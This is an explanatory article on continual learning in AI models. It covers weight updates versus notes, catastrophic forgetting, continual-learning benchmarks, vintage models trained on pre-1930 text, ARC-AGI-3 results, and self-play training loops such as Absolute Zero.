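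Byrnes is right about how information moves through the network, but his conclusion depends on how many layers it takes to grasp one new idea from a good explanation, and nobody knows that number. Suppose there are eight new ideas between school algebra and eigenvectors, each building on the one before. An 80-layer model could grasp all eight if each took five layers, for a total of 40, but if each took fifteen, it would need 120 and run out after the fifth idea. Notes help with long calculations, because a model that has written down that the eigenvalues are 2 and 5 can use those numbers without deriving them again. It's less clear that writing down an idea lets the model use it without having to work it out again.

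Another participant asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's result from the previous token. That would remove the 17-bit bottleneck. Even if the first layer's weights contained no linear algebra, they might only need to contain a general rule for learning, while the activations held the subject itself. If this worked, lasting learning might require a different kind of network rather than changes to the weights.

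Running the linear algebra experiment with two copies of the model would do much to settle the dispute. One copy would keep its weights fixed and have unlimited room for notes, while the other would train on the same books and on exercises it set itself. Researchers would then rank the test problems by depth, meaning how many new ideas each one builds on. If Byrnes is right, the frozen copy will fail beyond a certain depth however much it writes, a frozen model with more layers will solve deeper problems, and the trained copy will solve deeper ones still. If more notes keep helping at every depth, the commenter is right. If both copies fail, ordinary training isn't good enough either, which would fit Byrnes's belief that an important algorithm is still missing.

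Nobody has run the experiment, so Byrnes relies on indirect signs. One is that AI companies spend heavily on training data, though this is weak evidence, as it was in Patel's dilemma. Another is that models do worse in private codebases full of unfamiliar, interlocking parts. He also says that models haven't come up with useful new mathematical concepts, which is harder to judge now that AI has solved some famous open problems.

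### Training a model after release

Companies could keep training a model on whatever it encounters. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys older skills.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Now it has to learn to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second weight has no effect on this example, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The model gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one is now 4 instead of 2.

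The model could have fit both examples, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would give the right answer each time. Training on the new example alone didn't lead the weights to those values. One remedy, called replay, is to mix old examples with the new ones. Another is to allow only weight changes that keep the old answers the same. Here that means lowering w₂ by as much as w₁ rises, which leads directly to 3 and −1. In a model with billions of weights, trained on trillions of tokens, it's much harder to know which old answers to protect.

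A second difficulty is that models learn little from training on a short text as it stands. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it. A program trains the model on the list, then tests it with questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. The researchers tried five lists for each passage and used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write the kind that helped most.

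The researchers tested the method on a model with 7 billion weights. Without any training on the passages, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5 per cent, while adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of reinforcement learning on 50 passages each, the model scored 47.0 per cent with its own lists, slightly better than the 46.3 per cent it scored with lists by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. When the researchers trained it on 200 passages together, it scored 43.8 per cent.

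SEAL needs human-written questions and answers about each practice passage, which the researchers used to reward good lists. Once the model had learned how to study, it could absorb new passages without them. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, though its scores on them didn't collapse. The method is also slow, because testing a single list took 30 to 45 seconds.

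Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, made this kind of learning much faster. Their starting point was context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would have answered with the document in view. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the changed ones, the aim is to minimise

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) ),

where c is the document, x a question and y an answer. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match. Normally this takes a separate training run for every document. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second network, with 309 million weights, to read a document and directly produce the change that such a run would have made.

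The change takes a compact form called LoRA, which SEAL also uses. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it. A rank-8 change to a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix needs only 32,000 numbers, compared with the 4 million entries in the full matrix.

On SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, a 2-billion-weight model changed in this way reached 82.5 per cent of its score with the passage available. The change took less than a second, while ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results. On a harder test with longer documents, the fast method reached 85.7 per cent of the full-text score in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 74.5 per cent in nearly eight minutes for distillation with 25 practice questions.

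Doc-to-LoRA stores a document in a model's weights, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to understand what it reads. It aims to reproduce the answers the model would have given with the document in view, so if the model misunderstood a linear algebra textbook, the method would preserve those misunderstandings. That is partly why Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual learning. Still, a model could read one chapter, store it in the weights, and then start the next chapter already knowing the first. If this worked, the number of layers would limit how much the model could learn at once, but not how deep its understanding could eventually become. Charakorn and colleagues didn't test this. They also suspect that the changed model treats every later question as if it were about the stored document, which would be a problem for a model that had stored a hundred documents.

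Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more optimistic about forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need updating. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because he thinks all learning is continual.

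Backpropagation is the standard way of working out how much each weight contributed to an error. When engineers train a network on one task after another for a very long time, many of its units stop doing anything useful, and it gradually loses the ability to learn. Continual backpropagation trains as usual but repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to random weights. This mainly helps an old network learn new things. Resetting only little-used units should do little harm to old skills, but ordinary training can still overwrite the units those skills depend on. Sutton may have a more complete solution in mind. Oak Lab's trillion-parameter mind that learns continually on 20 watts is still a target, and its founders have a commercial interest in the idea.

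### Tests over a sequence of tasks

An agent that does better on its fiftieth task than on its first may have learned something, or it may have had easier tasks, more attempts or more computing time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a claim of continual learning needs evidence that the improvement survives delay and interference, that the agent revises what it learned when the world changes, and that the benefit extends beyond the episodes it remembers.

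*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of tasks in six fields, with patterns that a model couldn't already know from its training. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

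To measure learning, the researchers run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question. If the average scores are r_with and r_without, and the best possible score is r_max, then

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without).

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. A high starting score doesn't by itself raise a model's gain.

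The systems learned in different ways. Some kept the whole transcript of earlier work in the context window, and others wrote notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE maintains a playbook. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, condense the conversation when it gets long. The average gains in June 2026, in per cent, were:

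| Model | Whole transcript | Own notes | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, Codex 14.6, ACE 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the transcript beats dedicated memory systems. The best result did come from keeping the transcript, but GPT-5.4 did just as well with Mem0 as with its transcript, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error, which was ±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with its transcript. It is more certain that no system achieved much more than a quarter of the possible improvement.

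The gains varied widely between fields. Claude Code gained 65.1 per cent at predicting sales and 43.6 per cent on the database. The top-ranked system, Sonnet 4.6 with its transcript, gained little at poker or at working in an unfamiliar codebase. In a task about disease outbreaks, experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to learn, but no system found it. Spurious correlations seem to have misled the systems. Agents also tended to stick with early mistakes even when feedback revealed them.

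These sequences contain only tens of tasks, so a transcript often fits in the context window, which favours the approach of keeping the whole transcript. A year of office work would be a harder test. Stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested. None of the systems changed its weights, so the benchmark can't show whether changing them would have helped.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, found that results for memory systems depend heavily on the choice of tasks. They built sequences in which a later task could reuse part of an earlier solution, and compared them with sequences that weren't arranged this way. The arranged sequences clearly separated good memory systems from bad ones. In the others, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. Real jobs probably fall in between, since much of an employee's experience is useful again but nobody labels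 which part.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to professional work. More than 50 industry experts wrote 120 series of five linked assignments, covering 89 jobs. The best of 17 systems completed 47.67 per cent of the levels. Giving systems diagnostic feedback and another attempt raised the completion rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points, and some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the feedback.

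The best results with fixed weights come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and must work out the rules and the goal. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more moves than first-time human players needed. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a harness, a program that organises their work. The harness has the model write each game's rules as code, check the code's predictions against what happens, and use the code to plan. By the company's own figures, GPT-5.6 then scored 95.35 per cent, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 98.98 per cent. The harness reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the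 better result, which raised the scores somewhat.

This is a problem for the view that notes can't preserve much learning. A model doesn't have to understand a program again each time it uses it, because the computer will run it correctly anyway. But the games mostly involve objects, movement and goals, which models already know about from pre-training, so learning that a blue square opens a door takes less new understanding than learning linear algebra.

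Changing a model's weights can make it forget what it learned earlier, but agents that learn by keeping notes can be misled by old ones. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed seven runs with fixed weights, which completed between 34 and all 183 of the available levels. The agents wrote 4,786 scripts, but when they moved on to a new task, they tended to keep the rule they had discovered and discard the script that had established it. They also stored new notes separately from old ones instead of reconciling them, and out-of-date notes sometimes made them do worse.

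### Notes compared with weights

So far, keeping a document in the context window works better for recalling what it says than changing the model's weights. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that their model could easily understand in context, yet even with SEAL it answered fewer than half the questions from memory. Charakorn and colleagues got much closer to the score achieved with the full text in context, but still fell short.

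A model needs less memory to use a document stored in its weights than to read it in full. With a document of 128,000 tokens, the small model in the Doc-to-LoRA experiments needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to read the text, but less than 50 megabytes to use the stored version. The two methods can also be combined, and on two of the long-document tests the model did slightly better when it had stored the document and could also read it again.

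Few studies directly compare changing a model's weights with learning in context for skills that build up over many tasks. In one recent experiment on an adversarial task, an agent that kept training its weights on stored records of its own experience applied more of what it learned to later situations, and forgot less, than one that learned in context. Replaying the old records was essential. The result is encouraging for changing weights, but a single task can't show that the method would work for a whole profession, or that the model would keep its other abilities.

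Companies can combine methods. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested letting models learn from very long context windows for a few months, then including their successful work in the next training run. The learning would last, but each round would be limited to what a frozen model can learn from notes. If a frozen model can learn only a few layers of new ideas, as Byrnes's argument implies, a subject with ten layers might take several rounds. Byrnes doubts that models could invent useful concepts and train themselves on them this way without outside help. Models learning an established subject could at least check their notes against textbooks, but in a field that nobody has written up, they would need another way to tell which notes were right before training on them.

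## Experiments with material missing from the training data

A model trained on most of the web can appear to learn quickly when it is only recalling its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. For example, a model might use an obscure programming tool correctly after someone pastes the tool's manual into the context window. It may have learned from the manual, but its pre-training text may also have contained the same manual, several tutorials and a thousand programs that use the tool. In that case, the pasted copy did little more than help the model recall what it had already learned.

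To rule out the possibility that a model learned a subject in training, researchers need one that can't have been in its training data. They have tried a language with almost no presence on the web, models trained only on text from before the subject existed, and newly invented games. The model still has all its other knowledge, as a person would, so these experiments test how well it can use general knowledge to learn something new. Byrnes thinks no known algorithm can do this as well as people can.

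### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. For *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's materials on Kalamang: a grammar of more than 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters it shared with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned the language from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

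None of those models could fit the whole book in its context window. A few months later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could, and it translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. It seemed to have learned the language by reading the book.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helped. They separated the translated example sentences from the explanations of grammar and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. Training an ordinary translation program on example sentences worked about as well as giving a language model the book. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

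The scoring may be partly responsible, because a translation with the right words but the wrong endings still shares most of its letters with the correct one. Even so, the models learned mainly from examples. A field with a good textbook but few worked examples would have been hard for them, and many workplaces are short of both.

These models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of current systems, but the general worry persists. In *LingOly-TOO* (2025), Jude Khouja and colleagues took puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which should be solvable from the examples provided, and disguised the languages by changing their spelling. The logic of each puzzle stayed the same, but models did worse on the disguised versions, so some of their success on the originals had probably come from recognising the language.

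### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried to leave out everything since 1930, which is harder than leaving out one small language. Their vintage model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages.

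Python appeared in 1991, so talkie should never have seen it. The researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions into the context window and asked for a new one, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^100.

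A model that gets a problem right once in 200 tries would therefore solve it 39 per cent of the time on this measure.

Even with such generous marking, vintage models solved far fewer problems than their web-trained counterparts. Their only correct answers were one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the encoder turns x into (x + 5) mod 26, where "mod 26" means that counting wraps from z back to a. The model correctly wrote (x − 5) mod 26.

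Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but the model only had to change one character. A model that mostly copied the example, with occasional slips, would also produce the minus sign occasionally in 100 attempts.

General weakness doesn't explain most of the gap in programming. On basic language understanding and numeracy, talkie did about as well as its twin. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Poor scans probably account for some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on pages read by conventional scanning software learned 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70 per cent.

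Tests in modern English can also make a vintage model look less able than it is. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote some questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the style and setting of an earlier age. Their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, improved from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while GPT-2 XL, a small modern model, fell from 48.2 to 41.2. But talkie's score barely changed, so modern wording probably isn't why it struggled with Python.

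Some later text got into talkie's training data. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the larger one has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks happen when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. They matter less for the Python test, where talkie did badly, because a leak would have made it look better at programming.

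The vintage models improved at the task slowly but steadily with scale, so it is unclear how a much larger one would do. For the same reason, talkie is only a weak test of Byrnes's prediction that a model with fixed weights couldn't get far in linear algebra from textbooks. The model card *talkie web 13b base hf* lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A few example programs fit in that window but a textbook doesn't, so nobody has yet found out what talkie could do with one in its context.

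### The same model after 100,000 demonstrations

Talkie did much better once fine-tuning changed its weights. *talkie-1930-coder* describes how the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned it on 100,000 records, each showing the steps a coding agent took on a software task, such as opening files, editing code and running tests. This training adjusts the model to take similar steps. Ricdomolm started from the pre-trained model, before the conversational training that used feedback from a modern Claude model.

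The test was a 446-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects. A model has to find the fault in an existing codebase and repair it so that the project's tests pass. The vintage model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 problems in five runs, an average of 4.48 per cent. The web-trained twin averaged 5.75 per cent over three runs, or between 25 and 26 problems.

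According to the developer, ricdomolm, both models had the same recipe and fine-tuning data. Featherless' *ricdomolm/talkie-web-coder* (2026), a hosting company's page for the twin, lists the same number of records, packing length, optimiser and numerical precision. It omits the learning rate and the number of training steps, so the developer's word is the only evidence that those matched.

The gap of 1.27 percentage points is small, and part of it may be luck. The standard deviation between runs was 0.69 points for the vintage model and 1.04 for the twin. Dividing each by the square root of the number of runs gives standard errors of about 0.31 and 0.60 points for the two averages. The combined standard error is 0.68 points, so the gap is a little under two standard errors. The twin probably has a slight advantage, but a different set of problems or another training run could easily change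 its size.

The model talkie was trained on Edwardian novels, patents and court reports, yet it later learned to repair modern software nearly as well as a model trained on web data that included code. This gives some support to the view that general learning ability matters most.

But this took about 100,000 demonstrations. If they averaged 10,000 tokens each, that would be a billion tokens, or five times the number of words Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. A person who had never seen a computer would also need lessons, but far fewer. The other side would also predict this result, since the model could write only one-line programs from examples in its context window, but could fix some real bugs once it had a large supply of material made for the purpose.

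The comparison has other limits. Both models score near the bottom on a test where leading models now solve most of the problems, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. FineWeb also consists of web pages rather than software, and a twin trained on millions of complete programs might have done much better.

Repeating the fine-tuning with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records would be more informative. Two models that perform equally well after 100,000 records may have been far apart after the first 1,000, and the early part of the learning curve shows how quickly a model learns a field. A third model, trained on the same records from random weights, would show how much the old books had contributed. If it also reached 4 per cent, talkie's success would mostly reflect the size of the dataset rather than general knowledge.

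### Rediscovering later physics

Vintage models could also show whether an AI can work out something nobody had yet discovered. Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest trying inventions too, and mention Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

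The most direct attempt so far uses GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version, describes giving the model observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. Reinforcement learning then trained it to reason about why the old physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

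How impressive that is depends on how much the prompt gives away. The photoelectric effect is a good example. Light shining on a metal can knock electrons out of it. According to the wave theory of the time, brighter light should have thrown them out with more energy. In fact, brighter light releases more electrons, but the energy of each depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers energy in packets, so that the fastest electrons leave with energy

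K = hf − φ,

where f is the light's frequency, h is Planck's constant, and φ is the energy needed to escape from that particular metal.

Philipp Lenard published the measurement about brightness in 1902, so a model whose training data stops at 1900 has to get it from the prompt. That is fair, since Einstein had read Lenard. But if the prompt presents this one result as a challenge to existing physics, the model doesn't have to do some of the work Einstein did, which was to pick out the important experiment from the hundreds that physicists published in those years and to work out that the standard theory was wrong rather than the apparatus. If the model only answers that the wave theory can't account for the result, it has hardly gone beyond the question, whereas proposing packets of energy would be a real step, even with a strong hint about where to look.

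A stricter test would mix the result with other papers from the same years and not mention any contradiction. It could also require a prediction that isn't in the prompt. Einstein's equation implies that plotting K against f gives a straight line with the same slope, h, for every metal. A vintage model that predicted this without help would have made a discovery. Robert Millikan confirmed the straight line and measured its slope about a decade after Einstein proposed the equation.

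Reinforcement learning can give a model further hints about the missing material. If the grader gives higher marks to answers that resemble twentieth-century physics, the rewards reveal the answer. Ten yes-or-no marks are in principle enough to pick one explanation out of 1,000, and training involves far more marks than that. A convincing final test would have to use discoveries that played no part in the training.

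GPT-1900 has a more basic problem with its data. The version that scored 0.58 started from a base model trained on 22 billion tokens. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard 22-billion-token base contains some text from after 1900, which is why the project also made a stricter one. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900's instruction training used answers written freely by modern language models, whose own training data covers quantum theory.

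Luo and colleagues took more trouble to keep the future out of TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. When they trained it to follow instructions, every word of every answer had to come from a historical source document, apart from a short list of common function words. They haven't tested whether the model can rediscover anything, but they have measured how much later knowledge vintage models contain. They asked each model about 1,744 historical events and had a modern model judge whether the answer showed real knowledge:

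| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff that it knew (%) | Events after the cutoff that it knew (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, version trained on more instructions | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

These results use the looser of two standards, which doesn't require the right year. The tiny leak rates may understate how much later material was in the training data, because the models also failed to identify most of the earlier events they were supposed to learn. TypewriterLM identified only a fifth of the earlier events, so for each later event it identified, its training data may have included several others. Dividing the last column by the one before it suggests that later events are between 1.5 and 3 per cent as well represented in the training data as earlier ones. This estimate is rough, since a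 model can sometimes guess an event from its description.

Even a much smaller leak could spoil a rediscovery test. TypewriterLM's training text contains 54 billion tokens, so if one in a million came from after 1913, that would be 54,000 tokens, enough for a short popular book on relativity. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to journals that a library had dated by their first issue. The model had learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from one and of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from another. A scientific journal founded in 1880 could leak Einstein's work in the same way.

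So a success by one of these models would be hard to trust, and a failure would show little because the models are so weak. GPT-1900 answers 36.7 per cent of the easier set of school science questions correctly, where guessing would get about 25 per cent, so its failure to develop quantum mechanics would be unsurprising. Larger vintage models would help, and in April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one comparable to GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. In September, however, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest vintage models. The amount of surviving text also limits how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

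Modern models offer better evidence about discovery, because a proof that nobody has written can't be in the training data. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. Results like this show that models can do more than repeat what they have read. They don't show that a model can learn a field without its literature, though, because mathematics is among the fields for which companies have supplied the most text, practice problems and automatic checking. A good vintage model would still be worth building because it would start without the field.

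### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions to measure progress towards general AI, invents new things for models to learn instead of changing their training data. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. The foundation keeps some of the games hidden so that companies can't train models on them (ARC Prize, 2026).

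People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of moves an AI makes with the number first-time human players make, so it rewards learning in few moves as well as winning. An AI that finishes a level after hundreds of aimless moves gets less credit than one that forms a good guess early and tests it. A score of 10 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model solved one game in ten.

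This makes ARC-AGI-3 a fairly direct measure of sample efficiency, with moves as the samples. Thinking between moves does not lower the score, so a model can use far more computation than a person and still get full marks.

At first the models did terribly. Zeng and colleagues give the best verified score on the hidden games at launch as 0.51 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 per cent. The main scores since then are:

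| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up (%) | With earlier reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much two settings helped GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Under the official set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the settings on, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

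Some of the low early scores therefore reflected poor memory rather than poor learning. A person who had to play from their own notes, without remembering why they made their last move, would also do worse. The comparison also bears on whether written notes are enough for a model with fixed weights. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with notes alone and 99.9 per cent with its reasoning preserved, so its notes left out much of what it had worked out.

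ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan ahead. On 96 per cent of levels, it used fewer moves than the median person tested. In the standard set-up, it scored 38.6 per cent for about $48,000 at a medium thinking setting and 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 at the maximum. The maximum setting cost less because the model needed fewer moves, and so fewer calls to it.

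Systems behind the frontier can also learn this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents try a short series of moves, then record in files the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and the scripts that might be useful again. The test games don't change the model's weights. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including earlier reinforcement learning for one of the selected entries.

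These scores contradict the claim that AI systems always need thousands of times as much practice as people. AlphaStar needed at least hundreds of times as much StarCraft practice as a professional. But in ARC-AGI-3, a general model learns a game it has never seen in fewer moves than most people would need, without expert demonstrations of the game, a training environment built for it, or any change to its weights.

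Still, an ARC-AGI-3 game is much smaller than a profession. It has few rules, every move gets an immediate response, and models already have the basic ideas that saved people so much time in the video-game experiment. Learning tax law or how to run a restaurant means learning thousands of connected facts, and the consequences of a mistake may not appear for months.

It's also unclear how far the improvement reflects a better general ability to learn. Keeping the test games hidden stops models from memorising them, but a company can still train its models on many similar games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had warned that models' reasoning scores still depended heavily on what they already knew. The timing gives that warning some support. If models had already been good general learners in March, they should have done well on the first day, apart from the handicap of the set-up. Instead they scored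 under 1 per cent, and the best standard score passed 60 per cent only about five months later, after new models had appeared. Scores also rose over time on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, where the winning competition score went from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

A new kind of test is most informative before companies have had time to prepare for it. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will require players to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. If leading models, with their reasoning preserved, do well in its first week, that will be better evidence of general learning ability than any score a year later.

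## Experiments in which models make their own training tasks

A company that wants to prepare a model for unfamiliar games can pay engineers to write thousands of similar ones, but the model could also write them itself. AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without records of human games because a copy of itself was always an opponent of the right strength. Most fields have no opponent, so researchers have tried another kind of self-play, in which one copy of a model writes problems and another tries to solve them.

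### How the loop works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model invent its own exercises about short Python programs. A typical round goes like this:

1. The model, acting as proposer, looks at a few of its earlier exercises and writes a different program, along with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes or the two outputs differ, the system throws the exercise away. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key.
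3. The same model, acting as solver, sees the program and the input and has to predict the output by reasoning. It makes several attempts, and Python marks them.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that useful exercises and correct answers both become more likely.

In a second kind of exercise, the solver has to find an input that makes a program produce a given output. In a third, it has to write a program that fits some examples. In all three, nobody needs to know the answer in advance, because a computer can run a program far more easily than a language model can predict what the program will do.

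The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose the model proposes four exercises and the solver tries each one eight times. The first is to reverse a list, which the solver always gets right, so the reward is 0. The second is to add up the squares of the even numbers in a list. The solver succeeds six times, so its success rate s is 0.75 and the reward is 0.25. The third is to start with 7, repeatedly halve the number if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and count the steps until it reaches 1. The solver gets the correct answer, 16, twice, so the reward is 0.75. The fourth is to compute a long scrambling formula. The solver fails every time, so the reward is 0.

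Training makes the model more likely to propose exercises like the third, which earned more than the average reward of 0.25, and less likely to propose ones like the first and fourth. It also reinforces the two chains of reasoning that led to 16. Once the solver gets that kind of exercise right seven times out of eight, the reward drops to 0.125, and training pushes the proposer toward harder exercises.

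The formula seems to favour exercises that the solver can hardly ever do, but those usually produce eight failures and no reward. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer earns on average

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is highest when p is about 26 per cent with eight attempts, and about 6 per cent with 64. A company that uses more computation on each exercise can therefore train its model on exercises closer to the limit of what the model can do.

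### What the loop has achieved

The main experiment used a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, specialised for programming. Zhao and colleagues gave it one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they think it could have learned without it. The model's average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on three programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on six mathematics tests. The mathematics gain is more surprising because the model had practised only on programs. Models that other teams had trained on human-made programming tasks gained just 0.65 points in mathematics.

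The mean of the two averages was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model, which had been trained on 57,000 human-made mathematics problems. "Zero data" means only that people supplied no new tasks. The model had already been pre-trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics, and the researchers had designed the three kinds of exercise.

The same loop raised the general-purpose version of the Qwen model to about 46.8, almost the same score as the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned in the usual way after pre-training (46.7). The loop raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting model, from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-made mathematics problems raised it to 20.5. Larger programming models gained more, with gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The smallest seemed to level off within 200 training steps, while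 the others were still improving.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried the loop without Python. They train two copies of a model separately, one as a challenger that writes questions and one as a solver that answers them. The solver's most common answer to a question counts as correct. Huang and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning.

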